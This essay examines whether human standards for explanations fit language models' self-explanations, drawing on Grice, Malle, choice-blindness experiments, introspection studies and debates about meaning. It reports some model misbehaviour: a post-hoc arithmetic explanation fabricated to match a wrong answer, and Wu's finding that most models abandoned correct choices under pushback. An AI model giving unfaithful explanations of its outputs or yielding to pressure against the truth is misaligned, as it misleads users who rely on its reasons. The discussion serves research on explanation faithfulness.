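# Judging Language Models' Explanations by Human Standards

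## What people expect when they ask for an explanation

A large language model is a computer program that generates text after training on a vast body of human writing. People consult these programs about their health, money and work, and when an answer matters they often ask why the program gave it. The program responds with a few sentences that read much like a person's account of their own thinking. Researchers call this a self-explanation. People judge self-explanations with the same habits they have long used to judge one another's explanations. Whether those habits still work is a question for philosophers of language and psychologists as much as for engineers.

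*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two heart patients. Their descriptions differ only in age, but a model's prediction about heart disease changes between them. One patient in the paper's tests is a man between 40 and 50 with chest pain unlike angina, a flat ST segment (part of the heart's electrical trace), and normal blood sugar, cholesterol and blood pressure. Suppose the model predicts that the older of two such men probably has heart disease. A user asks why, and the model outputs "because of his age."

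A doctor might well have said the same. Anyone comparing the two descriptions can see that age changed the answer. But the user normally has only one patient, one answer and one reason, and has to decide how much to trust that reason.

### How a model produces an answer, and then a reason

Before the model runs, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the list at every position, mixing in information from earlier positions, so by the end of a patient's description the numbers can reflect the age, the chest pain and everything else that came before. Each list is an activation, which represents the model's internal state at one layer and one position in the text. The model uses the last layer's list at the last position to compute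 a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Answering "yes" takes one or two rounds, while a paragraph takes a hundred or more.

When the user asks for a reason, the same loop runs on a text that now contains the description, the answer and that question. The model can use activations from earlier positions as well as the words, so it may still have access to traces of whatever produced the answer. However, the loop does not guarantee that the explanation uses them.

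In *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) asked a model for 1/7 + 1/17 + 0.54 and got 0.8117. (The right answer is about 0.7417.) When they asked it to explain, the model generated a calculation in which the two fractions came to 0.7117 and adding 0.54 gave 0.8117. Both steps are wrong, since the fractions come to about 0.20 and 0.7117 plus 0.54 is about 1.25, but the calculation ends at the answer the model had already given. This was a single anecdotal test, and models have since become far better at arithmetic, but an explanation that comes after the answer still cannot have helped to produce it.

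A chain of thought reverses that order. The model generates the reasoning text before the final answer, so the reasoning is part of the input from which it computes the answer. The reasoning can therefore influence the answer, but need not. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) counts chains of thought as one type of self-explanation. Readers may not notice the difference between a chain of thought and an explanation written after the answer, since both are prose about reasons, but a claim about one does not carry over to the other.

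### Three questions in one word

"Why?" is ambiguous in the heart case. The user may be asking why the man has heart disease, in which case the answer is that arteries stiffen and narrow over the decades. This explanation is about the man's body. It can be found in any medical textbook, and medical evidence determines whether it is correct.

The user may instead want to know what supports the prediction, which is a request for a justification. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) uses this term for an account of why a decision is good that doesn't necessarily describe how anyone reached it. For example, "Heart disease is much more common at his age" is a justification. A second doctor can check it without knowing anything about the model, and can add better reasons that nobody had thought of when the model gave its answer.

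The user may instead want to know what made the model output "yes" rather than "no". This requires a causal explanation, whose truth depends only on facts about the model. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, make the same distinction between asking why a behaviour came about and asking why it is correct.

"Because of his age" can answer all of these questions, but it may be a good answer to one and a bad answer to another. Suppose the model's answer had depended on the flat ST segment and would have been the same at any age. The reply would still be reasonable cardiology and lend the prediction some support, but it would be false as an account of the model. If a quirk in the wording of the question had determined the answer instead, an accurate causal explanation would cite the quirk, but it would do nothing to justify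 the answer.

People mix these things up in everyday talk, mostly without harm. Kunz and Kuhlmann give the example of someone who says that 12 divided by 4 is 3 and explains it with a pizza of twelve slices shared among four people. The speaker almost certainly did not picture a pizza to get the answer, but the explanation gave the listener what they wanted, which was help in seeing that the answer is right. Nobody would call the speaker dishonest, because the listener had not asked how the speaker worked it out.

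### Contrast, selection and audience

Miller's survey is the usual starting point for what people want from an explanation. It draws on philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller wrote it because he was dissatisfied with a field that he thought relied mostly on researchers' own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Much of what he reports amounts to the claim that an explanation is more than a list of causes.

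Explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they don't state the alternative. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opened a door. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it shut, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is an equally good reason to do either. In the heart case, age helps explain why this patient got a "yes" when the younger man got a "no", while the flat ST segment doesn't, since both men have it. But age alone does little to explain why the model's answer was heart disease and not, say, a strained muscle. A user who types only "why?" leaves the listener to guess the alternative. Miller suggests that the normal or expected case is often a sensible guess, since people mostly ask for explanations when something surprises them. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber,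 whom Miller cites, don't accept that every question implies a contrast. They hold that people sometimes ask out of plain curiosity how a fact came about, and then want the whole chain of causes.

People also select which causes to include in an explanation. Miller quotes the philosopher Norwood Hanson's example of a death on the road, which a physician would attribute to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a town planner to tall shrubs at the turning. They may all be right. When the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, the fire needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but people blamed the seals because oxygen is present at every launch. Keil (2006), in *Explanation and Understanding*, calls explanations necessarily incomplete. So a reply that names only the patient's age is not defective merely because it omits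 other factors.

Models' explanations also have this trait. Kunz and Kuhlmann had three raters examine 200 instructions with outputs from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. About 64 per cent of the outputs contained an explanation, close to the share of cases in which the raters said they would have given one to a friend. Selectivity and illustrative examples were by far the most common features. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that these features most likely come from the many human explanations in the training text. If so, the resemblance reflects what the model learned to imitate and is very weak evidence of how it reached a given answer.

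People also favour explanations for qualities that don't necessarily make them true. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo argues in *The structure and function of explanations* that explanations fit new information into what people already believe, in a way that helps them generalise. This favours neat explanations, and *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (2016) reports that children and adults alike prefer simple and broad ones. In experiments that Miller describes, Lombrozo told participants about a patient with several symptoms, which either a single disease or a combination of diseases could explain. Without figures on how common the diseases were, people chose the single disease. Many still did when the figures favoured the combination, and switched only when it was much more likely. "Because of his age" has the same appeal because it gives one familiar cause that is easy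 to apply to the next patient. An accurate explanation might have to mention eight interrelated features, and readers would probably like it less.

Finally, explanations are social, because one person gives them to another. Miller describes a study in which participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted another pupil in a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. Participants who believed the partner already knew about George's character cited the circumstances of the fight, and those who believed the partner knew the circumstances cited his character. A cardiologist and a frightened patient should likewise get different answers to the same "why" question, and both answers may be good.

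### The rules of cooperative talk

If explaining is a kind of conversation, the rules of conversation apply to it. The philosopher Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, set these out as maxims that people follow when they cooperate in talk, and illustrated them with practical help:

- **Quality.** Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for. A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt. A doctor who has not looked at the patient's age should not cite it.
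- **Quantity.** Give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects four, not two or six. A printout of every activation in the model would fail this maxim badly.
- **Relation.** Be relevant. A helper should not hand over a good book while the cook is mixing a cake, and a lecture on the history of cardiology does not tell the user anything about this patient.
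- **Manner.** Be clear, brief and orderly.

Listeners assume that speakers follow the maxims, so they infer more than the words state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* repeats one of his examples, in which someone says they are low on petrol and is told that there is a station around the corner. The listener will assume that the station is open, though the reply doesn't say so, because it would otherwise be pointless. Similarly, a reader takes "Because of his age" to mean that age mattered most and that the speaker has left out nothing decisive. If the ST segment mattered just as much, the answer is true but misleading.

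The maxims can also conflict, and a speaker may have to choose between saying less than the listener wants and saying more than the evidence supports. People face this choice when they are asked what led to their own judgement and do not know. They can admit that they do not know, but if they give a fluent and specific answer instead, the listener cannot tell from it that they did not know.

### Reasons and causes

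People explain a deliberate act differently from a stumble. It is natural to ask someone's reasons for choosing a book, but very odd to ask their reasons for falling over. The psychologist Bertram Malle built a theory of everyday explanation on this difference. In his account, people explain intentional acts mainly by reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires in light of which someone decided to act. They explain unintentional behaviour by mere causes.

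Even intentional acts have causes that are not reasons. In *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, Knobe and Malle consider why Jessie punished her son. "Because she thought he broke the window" gives her reason. "Because she is a tyrant" may be just as true, but it gives a background cause, which led to her reasons without being part of her deliberation. Across six studies with more than 600 participants and 5,000 explanations, people explaining their own behaviour gave about one and a half times as many reasons as observers did, while observers gave about twice as many background causes. Knobe and Malle attribute this difference to the fact that people know their own reasons, or at least believe they do.

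The grammar of an explanation also affects how people read it. A woman who takes an umbrella will say "because it's going to rain", while an observer may prefer "because she thinks it's going to rain". People explaining themselves used the bare factual form about twice as often as observers did. "Because of his age" has the same form. It states a fact about the patient without mentioning what went on in the model, so it reads as the reason of someone who weighed the evidence. From the form alone, readers may assume a decision, a point of view, and a rational link between the two.

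People also usually give reasons to explain a particular occasion, not their behaviour in general. Someone rummaging through a cupboard may say that she wants the oregano, even if she knows that on most days she looks there for some other herb. Similarly, a doctor who cites one patient's age to explain a diagnosis has not claimed that age drives her diagnoses in general. A reader who takes a model's reason as a general rule about its behaviour is expecting more than people usually offer when they explain themselves to one another.

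Jacovi and colleagues apply Malle's scheme to AI, using the example of a self-driving car that hits a wall. Dirt on the camera made the software misread a 20 km/h sign as 50, the car sped up, and a hidden bump threw it off the road. People divide these events into the software's reading of the situation (a limit of 50), the causes of that reading (the sign and the dirt), and outside factors that contributed to the crash (the bump). They understand each part by imagining what would have happened if it had been different. With a clean camera, for example, the car would not have crashed. When an explanation omits a part, people fill it in from their own experience. "Because of his age" names part of the input but not how the model used it. A reader will probably think of ageing arteries, because a doctor would have had those in mind, but the model may have used the number quite differently.

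People tend to read human-like thinking into things that aren't human, and the habit is hard to break. In a 1944 experiment, people described moving triangles in terms of motives and emotions. More recent work that Jacovi and colleagues cite found that both computer-science students and people without such training read human-like thinking into AI systems because of the systems' explanations, especially when those explanations were in ordinary language.

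### Sincerity and commitment

Listeners normally assume that the speaker believes the explanation. Grice says we expect help to be genuine, just as someone who needs a spoon does not expect a trick one made of rubber. Sincerity is a weaker demand than truth, since people can be sincere and still wrong about themselves. Psychologists call a sincere but invented account of one's own behaviour a confabulation. Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better when the aim is to win a user's trust. But a patient who found out that a doctor had chosen an explanation because it was soothing would have grounds for complaint, however good the outcome.

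People also hold explainers to what they say. Grice remarks that a speaker who calls a man an Englishman and "therefore" brave has committed himself to the man's bravery following from his being English. "Because" commits a speaker in a similar way. Suppose a doctor cites a patient's age as the reason for not clearing him, and a colleague points out that the doctor cleared another patient of the same age, with the same test results, the day before. The doctor should then identify a relevant difference or retract the explanation. If speakers didn't have to defend or retract their reasons when challenged, listeners would have less cause to rely on those reasons.

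### What these standards take for granted

*Black Box Deployed* (2025), a paper on artificial moral agents, objects that asking language models for human-like, rule-based explanations assumes that they reason as people do, whereas their explanations are often produced only after the decision. This is a serious objection to treating an explanation as an account of what caused the decision. It is a much weaker objection to treating it as a justification, which can be sound even if it is produced afterwards. How far human standards apply therefore depends on whether the user asked for a cause or a justification, and on whether four assumptions hold.

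People expect the words in an explanation to mean something. If a model's reply cites the patient's "age", the word has to refer to the number of years the patient has lived. Otherwise, the reply can't be true or relevant, whichever "why?" the user had in mind.

**Someone is explaining.** Sincerity, commitment and reasons all seem to require a speaker who believes things and can answer for them. Grice's wider theory of meaning also depends on what a speaker intends a hearer to recognise. A user who only wants to know why older men get heart disease may not need a speaker if the text is reliable.

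**The explainer has access to the causes.** The maxim of Quality requires evidence, and for a causal explanation that means evidence about the model's own workings. The human standard is less strict than this suggests, because, as Miller notes, people asked to explain something usually can't see the causes directly and infer them from observation and prior knowledge.

**The account is true.** A speaker with access to the causes can still lie about them, and one without it can guess right. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it accurately represents what determined the model's output. Jacovi and colleagues treat faithfulness as useful but not necessary. For them, an explanation succeeds if it leaves the user with a picture of the system that further observations do not contradict. By that test, a user who concludes that older patients tend to get a "yes", and keeps seeing that pattern,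 has understood enough, even if the model's stated reason was a lucky guess. That may satisfy someone who wants to predict the model's next output, but it will not satisfy the patient who wants to know whether anything besides his age affected his result.

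## Whether people meet their own standard

Even a sincere doctor may also fail to give a true answer when a patient asks whether anything besides his age affected the diagnosis. If people regularly fail their own tests of a good explanation, applying those tests to a machine may seem unfair.

However, a standard can apply to people who often fail to meet it, just as a speed limit applies to drivers who sometimes break it. Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, describes the demand as an obligation. People who explain their own attitudes should cite the reasons for which they hold them, and should know that these are the reasons rather than guess correctly. For example, someone who believes it will rain tomorrow because of the forecast should cite the forecast. "I trust authority figures" might be equally true, but it isn't the kind of explanation she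 is obliged to give.

Keeling argues that people invent reasons because they want to have met this obligation even when they can't. She points to experiments in which people confabulated in writing even though the researchers had told them nobody would read it, which suggests they weren't just avoiding embarrassment. The rival view is that people infer their own reasons much as they infer other people's, and sometimes get them wrong. If Keeling is right, invented reasons are evidence that people accept the standard.

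### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gathered the best-known evidence that people fall short of their own standard. In what was presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

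In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, learning the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but almost none cited them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. Of the students who watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall, 55 per cent said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film.

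Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause them, rather than by recalling what went on in their heads. People who only read a description of an experiment made predictions very close to what the participants reported, as one would expect if both groups relied on shared theories about causes. On this account, people will be right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A man knows why he dislikes a stranger who has just hit him. A doctor trained to weigh age in heart cases will probably be right that she weighed it, but Nisbett and Wilson would put this down to her remembering the training.

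The experiments have limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A factor can also change a choice without being its main cause, so the reason a participant gave could still be the main one. That defence is weak for identical stockings, but it fits the detergent experiment well, since a student may have named Tide mostly because it was famous.

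Their doubt was also narrower than is often assumed. They doubted that people know the causes of their judgements and behaviour, but accepted that people know what they are attending to, and know their own feelings and plans better than observers do. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might accurately describe comparing the pairs and settling on the last one, without knowing that their order had influenced the comparison. She would be wrong to say that position made no difference, but that is no reason to distrust everything else she reports about her own mind.

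### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stockings experiment reveals a pattern across a group but can't prove any particular shopper wrong, since some of them would have picked the same pair in any position. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals in error. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

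Participants spotted only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Including those they identified in later interviews, the total was at most 26 per cent. Their explanations of the swapped faces were as long, detailed, emotional and confident as those of real choices. Some cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde. Others praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face, so the original choice still influenced what they said. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed they would have noticed such a swap.

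Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have caught the swaps if told to look for them. The detection rate also varies with the pictures. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected about 34 per cent of swaps with neutral faces and about 18 per cent with sad ones.

A more serious challenge is that people may notice a swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran computerised versions of the experiment with 64 people, measured their pupils, which widen with surprise, and afterwards asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. Participants identified 135 of the 206 swaps they had not reported, or about 65 per cent, and their pupils had widened at unreported swaps too. Some had thought they pressed the wrong key, and others had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment. But most of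 the unreported swaps involved colour photographs, where people later identified 115 of 138. With black-and-white faces, which are closer to the 2005 experiment, they identified only 20 of 68. Choice blindness is probably less common than the original figures suggest, but it still occurs.

The people who kept quiet pose another problem for the human standard. In the photograph experiment, ten participants reported no swaps, and eight of them said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. If they knew it wasn't the one they had chosen, they were being insincere rather than confabulating, and so broke Grice's maxim of Quality.

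### The parity argument

Findings like these suggest an argument for going easier on models:

1. People often misreport the causes of their choices.
2. Other people accept what they say as explanation anyway.
3. Models do not differ from people in any way that matters here.
4. So nobody should hold models to more than they hold people to.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies in which people chose between options with several attributes, as they would when renting a home, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers compared each report with the method they worked out from that person's choices. Accuracy varied a great deal, but people were often highly accurate, more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. *People confabulate with high confidence* links confident confabulation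 to decisions with weak internal support. People seem most likely to misreport when they hardly care about the choice, or when the cause is something that wouldn't occur to them, such as an item's position on a table.

It is also only partly true that people accept such explanations, since they often accept them as justifications rather than as accounts of what caused a choice. A friend who is told that someone chose a pair of stockings because it was sheerer can feel the fabric, and needn't care what caused the choice. When the cause matters, people stop taking one another's word for it. An employer who says he rejected a woman for lack of experience may have to show how much experience the men he hired had. Nisbett and Wilson warned other psychologists that asking people what influenced them may be quite misleading. One could therefore accept that people and models are alike in this respect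 and conclude that people's explanations should be checked more.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that people and models are alike in how they explain what they say. People who explain a remark do not report their neural activity. Choi holds that whatever produces a person's explanation has as little access to the brain's mechanisms as the process that generates a model's explanation has to the model's computations. On this view, someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that would make the answer make sense, and both people and models can supply those.

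Choi is right about neurons, but this settles little. A patient who asks what caused his diagnosis doesn't want a list of neurons or activations. He wants to know whether the answer would have been different if he had been younger, and a reply can be right or wrong about that even if the speaker can't observe the mechanism. Two speakers whose mechanisms are equally hidden may still differ greatly in how often they are right. (Whether models have privileged access to facts of this kind is a further question.)

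Another possible difference is that others can hold people to their reasons later, so a doctor who has cited age may change how she practises to fit that reason. A conversation normally doesn't change a model's trained parameters, so a reason the model gives in one conversation doesn't affect its output in later ones unless the software adds it to the input. Within a single conversation, earlier text does affect later output. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which researchers let random sampling settle a model's choice and then put that choice into the text. The model's later preference matched the choice in about 99 per cent of continuations, and its explanations followed the same choice. Consistency within a conversation is therefore weak evidence that the stated reason caused the choice. The difference in accountability is real, but a person's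 stated reason may still be false even if she stands by it later.

Listeners also share a psychology with human speakers. Nisbett and Wilson imagine a party with a very loud band. An 18-year-old says the music made the party better, and is probably right. A 40-year-old, asked to imagine being there, would expect the music to make it worse. People explain themselves with theories learned from their own group, and these are often roughly true of its members. A model learns the same theories from human writing, but in explaining its own output it applies them to a system that isn't human. The explanation may fit the model as badly as the 40-year-old's guess fits the teenager. This seems to me the most important difference between human and model explanations. A shared psychology can also hide errors, though, since a shopper's friends would probably also deny that an item's position affected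 the shopper's choice.

Finally, psychologists are familiar with the errors people make when explaining their choices. People overlook the order in which they saw things, the contrast with whatever came just before, and small causes of large effects. Researchers can therefore shuffle the stockings to account for the effect of order. Models' errors are newer, and when a model's explanation reads like a person's, readers may correct for the errors a person would make. But most people seem less familiar with human errors than psychologists are, as the 84 per cent who trusted themselves to notice a swapped face suggest. With enough testing, researchers could come to know models' errors just as well as human ones.

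### Whether a double standard is fair

Philosophers have argued over the same issue for automated decisions in general. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worried that regulators would demand more transparency from algorithms than anyone gets from people, perhaps because regulators overestimate how transparent people are. They thought explanations of algorithmic decisions should refer to beliefs and goals, as people's explanations do, rather than describe the system's inner architecture. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) replied in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people, and applied this argument to automated transport.

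"It took the limit to be 50" makes sense of the speed of the self-driving car with the dirty camera, and one might explain a human driver's speed the same way. But an engineer who has to prevent the next crash needs to know about the dirt.

One model may assess far more patients than any doctor could, so a single hidden quirk can affect all of them. Models are also easier to check. Anyone who can run the model can change only the patient's age and see whether the answer changes, whereas a doctor who sees the same file twice may remember it. People get some leeway because they are hard to check, and there is much less reason to give a model the same leeway. It is therefore reasonable to hold a model's causal explanations to a higher standard, even if people are no better at giving them. There is much less reason to do so for its justifications, because their soundness doesn't depend on who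 gives them.

### Models and people on similar tasks

Nisbett and Wilson noticed a flaw in earlier studies of self-knowledge. A stockbroker who correctly reports how much weight she gives to a company's earnings may only be repeating what stockbrokers learn. A good test must rule out answers based on general knowledge. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this by giving two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, preferences that nobody could guess.

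The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a flat. Each one compared options on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. An option's score was the sum of each attribute's value multiplied by its weight, and the decision-maker always chose the option with the higher score. The researchers then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The training examples never stated the weights.

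Next, they gave the models new choices and used the answers to estimate the weights the models had learned. They asked the models how heavily each attribute counted in separate conversations, so that the models could not infer the weights from their earlier choices. They then calculated the correlation between the reported and estimated weights, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly and 0 would mean no linear relation.

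| Reports compared with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The researchers further trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The training also improved reports about preferences the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. This second result is weaker evidence, because a general idea of what people like could shape both the choices and the reports.

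Plunkett and colleagues compare these figures with a human correlation of about 0.80, found by Morris and colleagues. That was the highest correlation anyone had observed in people, not a typical one. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that the two sets of weights have in common, which is about 29 per cent at 0.54, 56 per cent at 0.75 and 64 per cent at 0.80. The trained models therefore came fairly close to the best human result, though on a different task.

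The experiment is good evidence against the idea that models' reports about themselves can only repeat common sense. It doesn't show that the models introspected, because, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, learning the preferences may also have taught the models to describe them correctly. The models also reported general weights for a kind of decision, while the heart patient wants to know what determined one answer.

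In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested choice blindness in people and models. Fifty people read pairs of AI-written replies and picked the better one, as paid raters do when companies collect preferences for training. On four trials per person, the page asking for their reasons showed the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. One had chosen a reply about Venus and the name "morning star", then praised the accuracy of the substituted reply, which called Lucifer a planet.

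Wu gave fifteen models a similar task and then calmly told them they had made a choice they had not made. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 per cent of the time. Most models did far better than the people. But a model's original answer was still in its input, while the people had to rely on memory. A model could therefore reject the false claim by checking it against that text, without knowing why it had made its original choice.

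Wu tested how much depended on that text by having the models give only their choice at first, without reasons. Errors rose significantly in four of the fifteen models. The error rate of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent, but six models remained nearly perfect.

Wu also presented the right choice to the models as their own and pressed them to abandon it. Across the thirteen models with usable results, the median rate of giving in was 91.4 per cent. Wu didn't put people under the same pressure, so there is no human figure for comparison. Still, if a doctor dropped her diagnosis nine times out of ten when someone pushed back, people would soon stop asking for her reasons.

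## Whether a model's explanation means anything

Every comparison so far between people's explanations and models' has assumed that when a model outputs "because of his age", the words are about somebody's age. An ant crawling across a beach might by chance trace the same words. A passer-by could read them, but nobody would ask whether the ant's explanation was accurate. Some philosophers and linguists think a language model's output is much more like the ant's track than it looks.

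Their worry is about grounding, which is whatever connects words, or a system's internal states, to the things they are about. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace it to the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Someone who tries to learn a language from a dictionary in that language will find only more words, never the things they refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise the same problem for language models, which work with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. A model's vector for "age" may lie close to its vector for "elderly", but that doesn't connect either vector to anyone's age.

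### Words, speakers and understanding

Someone who asks whether a model's explanation means anything may be asking whether the words have a meaning, whether the model means something by them, or whether it understands them. The answers can differ. The words on an automatic railway sign have a meaning, but the sign doesn't mean anything by them. A patient who tells his wife that he has "a flat ST segment" means something by it, and the phrase refers to part of his heart trace, but he may understand very little about it.

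People's words can also mean something they did not intend. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) imagine a doctor who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child at school and accidentally sends it to a nurse. The nurse gives a patient a test at four o'clock. The doctor did not intend to order a test, but the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

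A user who wants to know whether age affected an answer needs the words of the explanation to have a meaning. The user may not need the model to mean or understand anything, any more than a passenger needs the station sign to understand trains. (Whether a model can assert something and answer for it is a further question.)

### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on form, the marks or sounds of a language, has no way to learn meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between a form and a speaker's communicative intent, which is the intention to affect a hearer's mind by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. Training text does not contain these intentions.

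Bender and Koller illustrated their argument with a story in which two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a catapult, so Bender and Koller expected it to fail.

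This has held up poorly as a prediction about language models. Current models give sensible advice about catapults, partly because they have far more text to learn from than the octopus had. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, the islanders never notice the switch. The octopus's messages would still seem to have no meaning of their own, since the octopus attaches none to them. No test of the replies could settle whether they have meaning, because the replies are perfect by assumption.

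Critics have also attacked the idea that text is mere form. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that people who understood the language wrote the text, so its words already had meanings. It adds that most people use words like "bacteria" and "nicotine" with only a vague idea of what they apply to. Other critics argue that patterns in text reveal a good deal about meaning. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, cites the finding that in some early systems the vector for "man" differed from that for "woman" in roughly the same way as "king" from "queen", although nobody had labelled any word as male or female. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues more boldly that statistical regularities in text can carry implicit grounding.

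Such patterns are good evidence that models learn how words relate to one another, but weaker evidence that they connect the word "king" to actual kings. Bender and Koller's argument is about what a system can learn, though, and words can have a meaning that the system producing them never learned, as the words on the station sign do. So the octopus's messages might have meanings even if the octopus learns none.

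Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2022), in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, applied Bender and Koller's conclusion to explanations. They took it as given that models learn form and not meaning, and drew a warning about readers. People understand language so effortlessly that when an explanation of a model leaves gaps, they fill them from their own knowledge of the world without noticing. The result may be a convincing and false story about the model. Sevastjanova and El-Assady call this rationalization, and cite experiments in which even random heatmaps increased people's trust in a model's predictions. To avoid the trap, they argue, an explanation must be accurate, complete and suited to what its reader already believes about language. (If Keil is right that explanations are necessarily incomplete, no human explanation is complete either.)

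They were writing mainly about heatmaps that highlight the words a model relied on. Readers can misread a highlighted "age" in this way whether or not models learn meanings. The claim about meaning matters more for self-explanations, because if the model's words mean nothing, the reader is supplying the whole explanation rather than just filling gaps in it.

### The argument from intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend that harsher conclusion. Their argument has two premises:

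1. A sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has the right kinds of intentions.
2. Language models do not have them.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

The case for the first premise begins with an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they naturally assume she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false. If so, her intention determines which of the two words "bat" she used, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

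They then extend the point to all words. Any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, and only convention gives it the meaning it has in English. "Boot" is footwear in Canada but can be part of a car in Britain, so a speaker has to pick up one set of conventions or the other. Intending a meaning isn't enough by itself. Sita can't use "boot" to mean part of a car in Toronto, where she has no reason to think anyone would understand her.

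Hardly anyone thinks about conventions before speaking, and small children talk without knowing what a convention is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore require only implicit intentions. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and whichever concept leads her to speak determines what she means.

In their view, models lack even this. The software splits text into tokens by how often strings of letters occur, not by what they mean. The letters "bat" get the same vector whether they refer to the animal or the club. The same kind of network can process images or proteins, and nothing in its numbers shows that they represent language. Training adjusts the model only to predict tokens.

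Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the outputs seem meaningful because readers supply the meaning. Someone who found the sentence about the bat in an ant's trail would automatically think of one kind of bat or the other, as though an English speaker had written it. They call this ersatz meaning and accept that it can produce knowledge. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot replies that a bat is a mammal that can. The user assumes that "bat" refers to the animal, because otherwise the reply would be irrelevant and obviously false. The user has learned something about bats, although on this account the word in the reply referred to neither kind of bat.

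The claim about the vector for "bat" is the weakest part of this argument. The vector is the same only until the layers mix in the earlier text. After that, the activations can differ between a page about caves and a page about cricket. Stone and Stojnić describe how training pushes the activations for "racket" one way near words such as "tennis" and another way near words such as "din", and cite evidence that models separate fine-grained senses of a word.

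Training a model to predict text doesn't imply that prediction is all it does. Millière and Buckner call the mistake of inferring this the redescription fallacy. For example, a model should follow "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. When researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, it became worse at matching verbs to subjects, which is strong evidence that it had been using that information.

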